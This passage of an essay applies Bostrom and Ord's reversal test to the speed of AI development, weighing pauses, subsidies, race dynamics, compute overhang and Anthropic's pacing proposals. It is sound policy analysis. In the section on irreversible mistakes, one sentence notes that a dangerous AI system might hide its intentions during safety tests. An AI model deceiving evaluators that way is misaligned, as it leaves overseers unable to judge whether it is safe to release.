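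Nordmann's objection to the example itself is stronger. Bostrom and Ord assume that the treatment is medically safe and affordable, so their argument, if it succeeds, shows only that such a treatment would be good. A real treatment might cause seizures, or work only for people who could pay for years of it. An opponent who expects these problems can reject the real treatment and still agree with everything Bostrom and Ord say about the imaginary one.

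Nordmann also accuses them of offering a false choice between believing that human beings are already perfect and endorsing enhancement. As stated, this charge is unfair, because the examples of the metric system and height both show how someone can reject a change without thinking the present value is ideal. He makes a better point in a note, where he objects to treating a human being as a collection of parameters that people can optimise separately.

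If a baker has adjusted her flour, water and oven temperature to suit a particular amount of yeast, using more or less yeast would spoil the bread, even if a different recipe with twice as much would make a better loaf. Similarly, if human patience, sociability and curiosity have adjusted to the present level of intelligence, raising or lowering intelligence alone could make things worse. This is an answer to the reversal test, not a reason to abandon it, and an opponent of enhancement who gives it should be able to say which other traits are involved and what would go wrong.

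Clarke is more sympathetic to the test, but he argues that it needs to be reworded and to be clearer about what kind of burden it imposes. The wording is indeed too demanding, because taken literally it requires a person who rejects both a small increase and a small decrease to explain why no change of any size would be an improvement. The baker can think she has the best recipe of its kind and still suspect that a very different one would be better.

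A similar problem arises when somebody fails the test. In their definition, Bostrom and Ord say only that failure is a reason to suspect bias. Later they infer that if people change their minds after applying the test, their earlier judgement was biased. But a woman might change her mind because the question made her think of a benefit she had overlooked. Her earlier judgement would then have come from ignorance, and it would have been just as mistaken without any attachment to the status quo.

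Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way of meeting the burden. Their list does seem to omit at least one, an appeal to long experience. Suppose a farmer plants beans among her maize in the same proportion as her grandparents did. She is sure that either more or fewer beans would be a mistake, but she cannot explain why. She may well be right, because her family could have found the proportion by trial and error without understanding why it works. That she cannot explain it scientifically is therefore poor evidence of bias. She still needs some reason to think that her ancestors tried other proportions, and there may be no comparable reason when a quantity is new or has never been under anyone's control.

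Clarke argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think. They say that it applies in principle to any continuous quantity, though they admit it will help more in some cases than others. But many disputes are not about a quantity. If a man opposes abolishing the monarchy, for example, there is no opposite of abolition for him to consider, and it would be silly to ask whether he wants two monarchs.

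The test is also one-sided, since it cannot detect a bias towards change. An enthusiast who wants more intelligence, longer lives and stronger muscles passes every time, however little thought he has given the matter, because he would oppose a reduction in any of them. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new, and Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, counters the charge of status quo bias with a "progress bias" of this kind. People who pass the reversal test have therefore answered the charge of status quo bias, but they may still be wrong about whether the change is good.

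Some opponents of enhancement do not dispute the burden. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement* (Monro, 2021) responds to the test by arguing directly against genetic treatments for intelligence, which is the kind of response the test is meant to produce.

### Reasons to keep what exists

All these answers treat existing things as replaceable by better ones, provided the drawbacks and risks of replacing them are small enough. Cohen (2011) rejects that assumption in *Rescuing conservatism*, where he defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He distinguishes between valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is and valuing it because of its special relation to oneself. A visitor to Florence might value Michelangelo's *David* in the first way, and a widow might value her ugly wedding dress in the second.

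Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain the view with a story in which Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the rare material to make a statue of Eve that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view he should keep the *David*, because destroying it would mean treating it as a mere container for beauty. Cohen applied similar reasoning to human nature. He would not have wanted genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, partly because traits such as envy are part of what makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

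If Cohen is right, the present value of a quantity can be a local optimum without any coincidence. Suppose each extra point of average intelligence adds 1 unit of value, and any change in the average removes 2 units by disrupting valued ways of life. Raising the average by a point would then produce a net loss of 1 unit, and lowering it by a point would produce a net loss of 3. If the average had always been 101, a one-point change in either direction would be bad for the same reason. The present value is a local optimum because people have built their lives around it, whatever it happens to be. But a rise of 5 points would still be worthwhile if it caused the same disruption, since it would add 5 units and remove 2.

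Cohen claimed that the reversal test did not apply to him because he was not a consequentialist and Bostrom and Ord discuss only consequences. Nebel (2015) disagrees in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. He imagines two drowning strangers whom he could save only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Taking it would be wrong, and he thinks that this wrongness can make it a better outcome if he leaves the lifebuoy with her, even though more people die. If doing the right thing can improve an outcome, so can preserving something valuable when there is a duty to preserve it. Cohen's view therefore has implications for consequences, and the test can be applied to someone who holds it.

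Nebel thinks that such a person will often pass, at least in part, because she can say that either raising or lowering intelligence would damage existing ways of life worth keeping. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for raising intelligence might still be stronger. He also describes her preference as a rational status quo bias, using "bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the tendency is a mistake. Bostrom and Ord use the word only for mistakes, so in their terms his claim is that some people they would suspect of bias have none.

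However, Nebel's defence of the status quo covers only things that are valuable in themselves, so existing is not enough to make something worth keeping. He imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, changing every sign and giving every driver vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left, and Nebel's defence gives them none. He also discusses Coca-Cola, which in 1985 replaced its recipe with one that had done much better in blind tastings, and met such opposition that it brought the old one back. Customers were attached to the original drink, but he doubts that it was valuable for its own sake.

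Pugh and colleagues accept much of what Cohen says about value but think it provides no general case against enhancement. Cohen himself allowed that large enough gains could outweigh the loss of an existing thing, and held that justice always takes priority. Some enhancements would also preserve what people value. A drug that stopped ageing would let people keep the memory and hearing they would otherwise lose. Improving something is also different from replacing it. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it was. Installing plumbing and electricity would be compatible with that, but building a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would not.

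They also suspect that what matters is usually a thing's history, not its mere existence. Suppose Michelangelo finished the *Eve* without touching the *David*, then thought of an even better statue that he could make only by destroying the *Eve*. Replacing an hour-old statue seems far less objectionable than replacing one that people have admired for centuries. If so, Cohen's kind of reason for preserving something is weaker when the thing is recent, even if it is just as valuable.

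The poisoned water supply also raises a problem for Cohen's answer. When the chemical is about to vanish, people have lived with an average of 100 for many years, and a rise to 105 will disturb the same customs and relationships that an enhancement would. So they have a conservative reason to prevent it. Suppose they could do so with a harmless daily pill, which avoids the objection about costly surgery. Anyone who still thinks taking the pill would be foolish must regard the conservative reason as fairly weak here, and should give it little weight against enhancement as well.

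Philosophers have continued to dispute why existing things should have this claim on us. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) finds four explanations in Cohen, rejects three and develops the fourth, which is that certain qualities of a thing directly justify conserving it. On this view, a cathedral might be worth preserving because it is beautiful, not because it is part of the status quo. Someone who reasons this way does not have to defend a bias towards the status quo.

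Nebel warns that people can use conservatism to rationalise a preference they hold for worse reasons. He sees no reason to preserve existing harm and injustice. In an example he takes from Cohen, ancient Egypt had both the pyramids and slavery, but admiration for the pyramids was no reason to keep slavery. When the status quo is a number, a person who relies on Cohen to reject both an increase and a decrease must likewise identify something valuable that exists now and show that either change would harm it.

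## Applying the two tests to the speed of AI

Researchers could also measure the speed of AI, at least roughly, for example by how quickly AI systems learn to do longer tasks. If today's speed is 100, someone like Ruth, who opposes both a slowdown and acceleration, seems to think that both 95 and 105 would be worse. The reversal test applies to her view as follows.

1. AI could advance at many different speeds.
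2. The consequences depend on the speed, and only a few of the possible speeds are local optima.
3. Nobody chose today's speed for its consequences, and nothing else is likely to have pushed it to a local optimum.
4. So it would be a coincidence if today's speed were a local optimum.
5. Anyone who thinks that slightly slower and slightly faster progress would both be worse wants to keep today's speed.
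6. So she should explain why it is worth keeping. If she cannot, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

Other speeds are clearly possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes four broad scenarios for AI up to 2030, including one in which capabilities hardly change, and treats them all as plausible. If Amodei is right that AI began to advance drastically faster in the summer of 2026, someone who thought the pace was about right that spring and still thinks so in December has approved of two very different speeds. The best speed may have risen along with the actual one, but that person should be able to explain why.

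The claim about local optima assumes that speed makes a difference. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace lists objections she had heard to slowing AI, including that it would be futile because everyone would probably die a few years later. Someone who believes this thinks speeds of 95, 100 and 105 are about equally bad. They don't claim that either change would make things worse, so they don't have to explain why the current speed would be a local optimum.

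*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI companies as rivals in a race, starts from the worry that each firm may refuse to slow down because a rival would press ahead. AI would then advance faster than is good for everyone. Economists who study innovation have more often worried about the opposite problem, that new technology arrives too slowly because inventors receive only part of the benefit. There is no obvious reason why these two pressures should balance at exactly 100.

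Someone who opposes slowing AI down must either favour speeding it up or give a reason not to, and there are several serious reasons she might give. People sometimes overstate the argument by shortening it to a slogan: if you oppose slowing AI down, you ought to want to speed it up. By that logic, a doctor who refuses to lower a patient's dose would have to raise it, even if she had set the dose by testing his blood every week.

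She may also have rejected less than it seems, since the test is weaker for large changes. If the current speed is 100, someone who opposes both a pause and a doubling could easily be right even if the best speed were 80 or 130. Asking her about 95 and 105 is more revealing.

### Which quantity to reverse

The rate of progress and the date on which a capability arrives are different quantities. Faster progress normally means an earlier date, but it can also lead to a later one. Suppose a cure requires 60 units of progress. At 10 units a year, it takes six years. At 15 units a year, it should take four, but if haste causes a disaster after two years and governments then ban the research for five, the cure takes nine. An AI enthusiast might therefore want slower progress now. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) expresses this idea in a subtitle: "Slow AI is smooth AI,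 smooth AI is fast AI".

Faster progress now may also not make powerful AI arrive any sooner. Grace considers the possibility that the money available for computer hardware grows by a certain amount each year, so companies that push ahead now have to progress more slowly later. Powerful AI would then arrive on the same date, but people would have had longer to study systems nearly as powerful. Someone who cared mainly about safety could therefore favour faster progress now, though Grace thinks the argument could go either way.

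Ruth cares about when a cure arrives, so she might start with that date. She would surely take an earlier cure if nothing else changed, so her objection to acceleration must be to something that comes with the earlier date, such as less time to make AI safe.

The same change in speed can also have different effects at different stages. Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop a risky technology, likewise describes the pause proposed in a well-known 2023 open letter as premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. So a person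 who opposed slowing AI in 2023 and supports it today is not necessarily being inconsistent.

The strictness of regulation is also separate from the speed of AI. A law that made companies publish their safety plans would make regulation stricter, but it might barely affect the speed of AI. Public money for data centres would raise the speed without relaxing any rule. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, believes that societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily and finds it hard to name one that they clearly regulate too little. He can therefore say which direction he would prefer. Someone who wants the rules neither tighter nor looser also has to explain why the current level of strictness is right.

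Bostrom and Ord suggest in a footnote that their tests may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement. If so, they think this may be because people have more experience of changing economic policies and are less biased about them. People have little experience of regulating advanced AI, so their explanation would give little reason to trust people's first reactions to regulating it.

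Another candidate is the share of spending that goes to safety. Suppose a company spends £95 million on making its AI more capable and £5 million on making it safe. Moving another £5 million to safety would slow capabilities work slightly and double the safety budget. Grace counts such a shift as one way of slowing AI down. Ruth might welcome it and still oppose a plain slowdown, in which both budgets shrank by the same proportion.

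She might also object that AI doesn't have a single speed. Perhaps medical tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could advance faster while general-purpose systems advanced more slowly. Grace thinks that fairly narrow systems could do a lot for medicine. Barnett doubts it, because more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which depended on industries that did not yet exist, including the large-scale production of liquid helium. In his view, AI that could do most kinds of human work would help medicine far more than specialised tools, but its usefulness also makes it dangerous. Ruth can choose one speed for medical AI and another for the rest if Grace is right, but not if Barnett is.

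It also matters whose speed is changing. Grace works through a simple game in which two players decide whether to build advanced AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is an even chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10. If there is no disaster and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other.

If the rival builds, a player who also builds can expect to lose 6, which is the 1 she loses by building plus half of 10. A player who holds back loses 10, either in the disaster or to her rival. If the rival holds back, a player can expect to lose 1 by building and nothing by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. The head of an AI company could want the whole industry to slow down but refuse to slow down alone, without being biased towards the present speed.

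Grace also has more detailed models, some with surprising results. In one example, a player facing a reckless rival should put all her effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of her safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. Grace doesn't put much faith in these models, but she uses them to argue that it is far from obvious whether someone in a race should go faster or slower.

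### A ban is not the opposite of a subsidy

Ruth opposes both a pause and public money for computing centres. These policies push the speed of AI in opposite directions, but they also differ in how coercive they are. A ban forces people to stop doing something, under threat of prison in the Sanders–Casar bill, while a subsidy doesn't force anyone to build anything, although taxpayers have to pay for it. A libertarian could reject the ban as coercive and the subsidy as a waste of taxes without having any opinion about the best speed for AI. Barnett objects that imposing caution on a whole society usually takes coercion and restricts people's freedom to experiment, so he does not accept caution as the neutral starting point.

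One remedy is to use the same kind of policy in both directions. A government could tax AI computing at a rate that would lower the speed to 95, or subsidise it at a rate that would raise the speed to 105. It could share the tax revenue equally among the public and collect the cost of the subsidy in the same way. The two policies would still differ, since companies prefer subsidies to taxes, but they would be much closer to opposites than a ban and a subsidy.

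A cleaner remedy is to consider a change in AI's speed that no policy causes. Suppose a large chip factory is due to open in June, and Ruth reads that it will open three months late, which will slow AI slightly. She can ask herself whether this is good news, and then whether it would be good news if the factory opened three months early instead. If she thinks both would be bad news, coercion and taxes cannot explain her view, and she needs some other reason for preferring June.

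Once she has answered, she can consider the policies again. Suppose she decides that the delay would do 3 units of good and the early opening 3 units of harm. A ban that slowed AI by the same amount might do 5 units of harm through lost freedom and added paperwork, so she would oppose it. She would also oppose the subsidy. She still passes the test, because she would welcome slower progress if it came without the harms of a ban.

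Real choices usually involve more than two policies, and Bostrom and Ord suggest comparing them in pairs. Ruth could first decide whether she wants a tax on AI computing. Then she could ask whether companies should have to spend more or less on safety than they would under the policy she chose.

### Who defends the present speed

Barnett, one of the best-known participants in the debate, wants AI to go faster, mainly because he expects it to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of living people. He gives little weight to effects in the distant future, which he thinks nobody can predict. He also rejects the idea that human extinction caused by AI would necessarily be an astronomical loss, since the AI systems might build a civilisation of their own. He still considers extinction a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, and he weighs it against the lives that faster progress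 could save.

Barnett would accept a year's delay to AI if it lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a decade's delay for 1 point. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die during that decade who might otherwise have lived. With a world population of eight billion, lowering the risk by 1 point would save an expected 80 million lives, far fewer than would be lost during the decade. A one-year delay would lead to nearly 100 million deaths, but lowering the risk by 10 points would save an expected 800 million lives. On these figures, a delay must lower the risk by a little over 1 percentage point for each year it lasts to save as many lives as it loses. Barnett favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would do little to reduce it.

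He adds that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good argument against keeping AI in the laboratory, but a weaker one for making it advance faster. If a new generation of AI arrives every three months instead of every six, people have half as long to notice what is wrong with each one.

At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want development to stop. Yudkowsky titled an article for *TIME* "Pausing AI Development Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", according to Longterm Wiki. In a passage that Grace quotes, he argues that restraint by the leading companies would only delay disaster, because hardware and software would keep improving until less careful groups could build dangerous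 AI too. He thinks only halting all progress in both worldwide would remove that deadline.

People who want to halt AI reject its current speed, but they defend the status quo in another sense, because a halt would keep AI's capabilities at their present level. One can apply the reversal test to capability instead of speed by asking them whether AI should be slightly less capable than it is now. Those who say yes pass the test again. Those who say no can answer that today's systems are useful and that a deadly level of capability lies somewhere ahead, but nobody knows where. They can believe that going further is too risky without believing that today's level is ideal.

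The people Grace described in 2022 are closer to Ruth. They feared that AI might cause human extinction, and many of them thought it important not to speed AI up. But in her experience, which she says was limited to one corner of a large community, they dismissed actively slowing it down, often without much thought. They seemed to reject a change in one direction and refuse to consider a change in the other, which is the pattern the reversal test is meant to detect.

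Their reasons make the case less clear. Some said that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, leaving the future to less careful ones. Others thought that coordinating the whole world was hopeless, or that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends who worked on AI. These are objections to trying to slow AI down. Someone who accepted all of them could still be delighted to read that the chip factory would open late, in which case she isn't attached to the present speed. Her mistake, if she makes one, is more like omission bias, because she holds herself responsible for the progress she causes but not for the progress she could prevent.

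Grace argues that most of these objections are weaker than they look. Societies often hold back valuable technologies. By her account, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have also avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement. She notices a double standard in people who treat enormous difficulties in making AI safe as a reason to work harder, but treat difficulties in slowing it down as a reason to give up. She tentatively favors slowing AI, though she mainly asks people to think about it.

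### Why that much and no more

Someone who wants to slow AI from 100 to 90 doesn't have to explain an attachment to 100. But we can ask her whether 85 would be even better. If she thinks both 85 and 95 would be worse than 90, she is treating 90 as a local optimum and should explain why. Unlike Ruth, she chose her number, and a careful choice might well land near the best value. But she may have chosen it by starting at 100 and moving down a little, much as the previous commissioner's figure influenced the students who divided the water. A proposal to speed AI up modestly could come from the same habit.

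Anthropic has set an unusually precise waiting period to examine. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

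The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

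Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach the dangerous level. Over six generations, the voluntary wait of 14 days would total 84 days, and the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would total between 360 and 540 days. These figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei estimated that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumption, the proposed law might barely provide a year, and the voluntary wait would provide far less.

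In Amodei's defence, he calls the 14 days a first small step and an experiment, so he isn't claiming that they are the ideal length. A company acting alone also has to worry about rivals in a way that a legislature does not. People can know which way to move without knowing where to stop, just as someone whose shower is too hot can turn the tap a little, wait, and turn it again. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to slow down but named no speed, so they don't have to defend a particular one.

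The dispute over days reflects a larger disagreement about the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei believes companies can make the risks acceptable by operating very well and being moderately cautious. If that belief is correct, a modest slowdown could be about right. Mowshowitz thinks even the best practices Anthropic has in mind are badly inadequate, and anyone who agrees has reason to want a much bigger slowdown, or a halt.

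Some proposals make the speed of AI development depend on a condition instead of fixing it in advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race in which a company that is behind always races, while the leader races until its capabilities are a chosen distance ahead of safety and then pauses. If safety is at 40 and the distance is 10, the leader stops at 50 until either safety or its rival catches up. This restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is fast, the hazards are large and the companies are patient. But even very fast safety research doesn't rule out an all-out race.

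*Pause For Thought*, an overview of a debate about pausing AI, describes a "regulatory pause" that would last until society had finished preparing for more powerful systems. *Technology Speed Limits* weighs learning about a technology by developing it further, which is risky because people cannot reverse the step, against learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. Someone who relies on either paper's approach has a reason for how much she wants to slow AI, although she may have to defend details such as choosing a distance of 10 rather than 8 or 12.

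### A chip shortage and a research boom

The two invented stories below adapt the double reversal test to AI, replacing the poison with a change in the speed of AI development. They can help people examine their own opinions, but they are not evidence about what will happen to AI.

In the first story, an earthquake damages several chip factories, and the shortage cuts the speed of AI from 100 to 50. On the same day, the government lets AI companies use its idle computers, which brings the speed back to 100. A few months later, the factories reopen. If the government does nothing, the companies will have both their own chips and the government's computers, and the speed will rise to 150. The government could instead take its computers back at no cost and keep the speed at 100.

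Ruth thinks slower progress would be worse, so she presumably approves of lending the computers. If she would then let the speed rise to 150, she has a strong though not conclusive reason to support lending them today, without any earthquake. If she would take them back, she has been consistent, but she still has to explain why 100 is better than 150. (Taking them back is free, which avoids the problem that the surgery posed in the original story.)

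In the second story, AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, and the speed doubles to 200. On the same day, a new law restricts companies to half of their computers, which brings the speed back to 100. After a few months the AI systems run out of easy discoveries and the boost ends. If the law stays, the speed will fall to 50. If the government repeals it, also at no cost, the speed will stay at 100. Someone who supported the law and would now keep it has a strong reason to support such a law today. (A law that simply capped the speed at 100 would spoil the story, because the speed would stay at 100 when the boost ended and there would be nothing left to decide.)

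Each story is a check on the other. The table shows four sets of answers from people who would all support the law when the boost begins.

| When the shortage begins | When the shortage ends | When the boost ends | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend the computers | Let the speed rise to 150 | Repeal the law | She prefers a speed above 100 |
| Accept a speed of 50 | Nothing to decide | Keep the law | She prefers a speed below 100 |
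| Lend the computers | Take them back | Repeal the law | She prefers 100 and should say why |
| Lend the computers | Let the speed rise to 150 | Keep the law | She contradicts herself |

The person in the last row chose 100 over 50 during the shortage and 50 over 100 after the boost. No opinion about the best speed would explain both choices. She more likely dislikes undoing policies, which resembles the preference for inaction that Ritov and Baron found. She would have seemed to favour acceleration if she had heard only the first story, and a slowdown if she had heard only the second.

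Barnett expects real governments to behave similarly. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he argues that officials would probably extend a temporary moratorium by default, as he thinks happened with a German moratorium in 2011. He suggests that some people would support an extension to protect their jobs, and others merely to keep things as they were. If he is right, the survival of a pause would be poor evidence that people had found slower progress better.

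The comparison with the poisoned water supply fails because a temporary slowdown leaves AI behind. People's intelligence recovers when the poison disappears, and they are no worse off than if it had never changed. The speed of AI also recovers when a chip shortage ends, but AI remains behind where it would have been. Suppose the shortage had lasted two years and the government had done nothing. AI would have made one year's progress in that time, a cure due in 2032 would arrive in 2033, and in Ruth's example 12,000 people would die because of the delay. She might then want a speed of 150 for two years so that AI could catch up. This would give her no reason to want 150 today, when there is no lost year to make up.

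The second story would have a similar problem if the boost had lasted a year before the law took effect. AI would be a year further ahead than safety researchers had planned for, and Ruth might keep the law for two years so that they could catch up. Both policies therefore begin on the same day as the events they offset. The stories also have to be short, because after a ten-year shortage AI would be ten years more advanced than it is now, and the best speed might be quite different.

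Even with these precautions, slower and faster progress differ in the permanent harm they can do. Later speed can make up for a slow year but can't bring back the patients who died during it, whereas nobody can uninvent a dangerous system that arrived too early, even if governments slow down afterward.

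## Reasons for opposing both slowing and accelerating

Ruth still has to explain why she prefers a speed of 100 to anything slower or faster. Many arguments in the AI debate count against changing course, and some are good. But to defend the speed itself, she needs a reason that counts against both slowing down and speeding up. The reason also has to hold when no policy causes the change, as when a chip factory opens three months late or early. A reason that fails either condition may still be a sound objection to a ban or a subsidy.

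### Competition, investors and the law

Ruth might say that a speed can be sensible even if nobody chose it. Nobody chooses the price of bread either, but a baker who charges too much loses customers, and a shortage raises the price until more people bake. Perhaps similar pressures set the speed of AI: companies with dangerous products lose customers, investors leave when they expect poor returns, and courts make companies pay for damage. If these pressures work well, it is no coincidence that today's speed is about right.

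Investors do change their minds. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) discusses the November crash, which wiped out some $3 trillion of market value, and argues that AI shares were already falling because people doubted that revenue would match investment. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The crash may show investors correcting a mistake, but if Gartner is right, the mistake was huge. In September, before the crash, Ruth could have said just as confidently that the market had found the right speed.

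Investors also have little reason to correct mistakes that other people pay for. Suppose a new system will earn a company £10 billion and bring its customers another £5 billion of benefits, but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs £2 trillion. The expected damage is £20 billion, so society would be better off without the system. But the company can lose at most the £500 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only £5 billion and it goes ahead.

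Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) use an economic model to reach the same conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, companies adopt a technology at the wrong rate when they don't bear all the damage it does to society. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly.

A government could charge companies for the damage their AI causes, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such taxes don't fully solve the problem, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each of them believes. For example, a fine payable after a disaster does little to deter a developer who is sure no disaster will happen.

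The company heads who endorsed Amodei's call to slow down seem to think that competition has made the pace too fast. Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed two days before the call. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, gives a reason to discount the endorsements. He believes that concern for safety motivates the proposal, but he thinks slower progress would also relieve the leading companies of several business problems that rapid improvement has created.

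Even if the market did work perfectly, that would give Ruth a reason to leave it alone, not a reason to keep the speed at 100. She would have to accept a speed of 50 after a crash and 200 after a boom.

### The cost of changing course

Suppose the computing power available to AI companies doubles every year, and they train a new generation of models after each doubling. A government bans training for three years, but factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, companies have eight times as much computing power as when it began and can skip two generations. Researchers never get to study the skipped models, in which they might have found warning signs about the next ones. People in the debate call the unused capacity a *compute overhang*.

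Better algorithms could make the jump larger. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms would be much harder for governments to monitor than large collections of chips. As algorithms improved, any computing power that escaped the restrictions would become more useful for building advanced AI. He also worries that a sudden release of accumulated progress could harm a society that had not adapted to it.

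In *yams's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer yams calls the argument from overhang almost indefensible, because progress in AI has greatly sped up chip manufacturing. Manufacturers expand because AI companies want to train bigger models. If governments banned bigger models, there would be fewer chips to stockpile.

Wolajacy fears the opposite of an overhang. On this account, AI progress looks exponential only because investment keeps growing, and it looks much less so after controlling for the amount invested. Investors scare easily, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Progress would then depend on Moore's law alone.

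Both outcomes are reasonable to fear, but each makes the other less likely. If investors pull out, companies won't accumulate a huge stock of new chips, and if investors keep funding chips, restarting should be fairly easy. Existing chips and new algorithms could still cause some overhang after a collapse in investment, but an opponent of a pause cannot give both dangers full weight.

A badly designed slowdown may also hardly slow anything, because companies can make up for a delay without any dangerous jump. For example, Anthropic plans to delay the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model in which this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's 14-day wait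 before using new AI models in AI research does better in Lifland's model. If the company kept this up while AI took over its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

If investors are as nervous as wolajacy thinks, keeping today's speed won't prevent an AI winter either. The November crash happened without a pause. MacCarthy and Klaus even think slower growth in data centres could help developers by making them concentrate on useful applications.

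The cost of changing course is therefore a good reason to avoid a long, sudden halt. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a small tax on computing that lowered the speed from 100 to 95, since this would leave few chips idle and probably frighten few investors. It may also be a reason to oppose acceleration, because companies that borrow more to build faster would lose more if revenue fell short.

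### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Barnett begins his case against a long pause with past moratoriums. Some ended quickly, including the one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Others became lasting bans, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date.

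He expected officials to ask for proof that new systems were safe. Nobody knows how to provide such proof, since a dangerous system might hide its intentions during tests. If officials feared a sudden jump in capabilities, they would also have more reason to extend a pause the longer it lasted.

But Barnett also argues that a very long pause would be hard to enforce. The price of computing has tended to halve every two or three years, so he thinks a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Better algorithms would weaken it further. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. That is a good reason not to attempt such a long pause, but it also means a pause enforced by ordinary means is unlikely to last forever.

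Grace compares people who fear that AI development would never restart after a pause to a man on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She thinks such people put too little trust in future generations, who could restart it themselves. According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 but let them back after twenty days. This is weak evidence that a pause would also end quickly, because a company losing sales every day will fight a restriction harder than patients will fight a pause that delays a cure nobody has invented yet.

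A catastrophe that killed everyone would be permanent, while a pause might not be. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of such a catastrophe from 10 to 6 percent but has a 5 percent chance of ending AI progress forever. If a world without advanced AI is half as bad as extinction, that 5 percent chance is as bad as a 2.5 percent chance of extinction, so the 4-point reduction in risk makes the pause worthwhile. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the pause isn't worthwhile, because 5 is more than 4. Much of the disagreement between Grace and wolajacy is about how likely a pause is to become permanent and how bad that would be.

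People may disagree about whether a slowdown would teach anyone how to avoid harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this depends on how people learn about harms and whether they can reverse adoption. His model is about how widely people use AI, not how capable it is.

This example, with invented numbers, works like his model. Using an AI system in every hospital for a year brings a gain of 1 if the system is safe and a loss of 3 if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 26 percent, so the expected gain is 0.74 and the expected loss is 0.78. If the hospitals couldn't learn anything from using the system, they should not use it.

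Now suppose that a year of use in every hospital would reveal any harm, and that the hospitals could then stop. They should expect to lose 0.04 in the first year. They would continue into the second year only if the system was safe, so their expected gain that year would be 0.74. They should therefore adopt the system quickly, despite the small expected loss in the first year.

If the hospitals could never stop using the system, adopting it everywhere would mean an expected loss of 0.04 in each year. They would do better to try it first in about half of the hospitals, which would give them an even chance of discovering any harm, and extend it to the rest if they found none. The expected gain over two years would then be about 0.14, even though the first half could not stop using it if they found harm.

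The table gives Gans's general results. An optimist here is someone who, on present evidence, expects AI to do more good than harm.

| | People discover harm only through real use | Laboratories can discover harm first |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop using AI | Adopt faster | No change |
| People cannot stop using AI | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists don't change |

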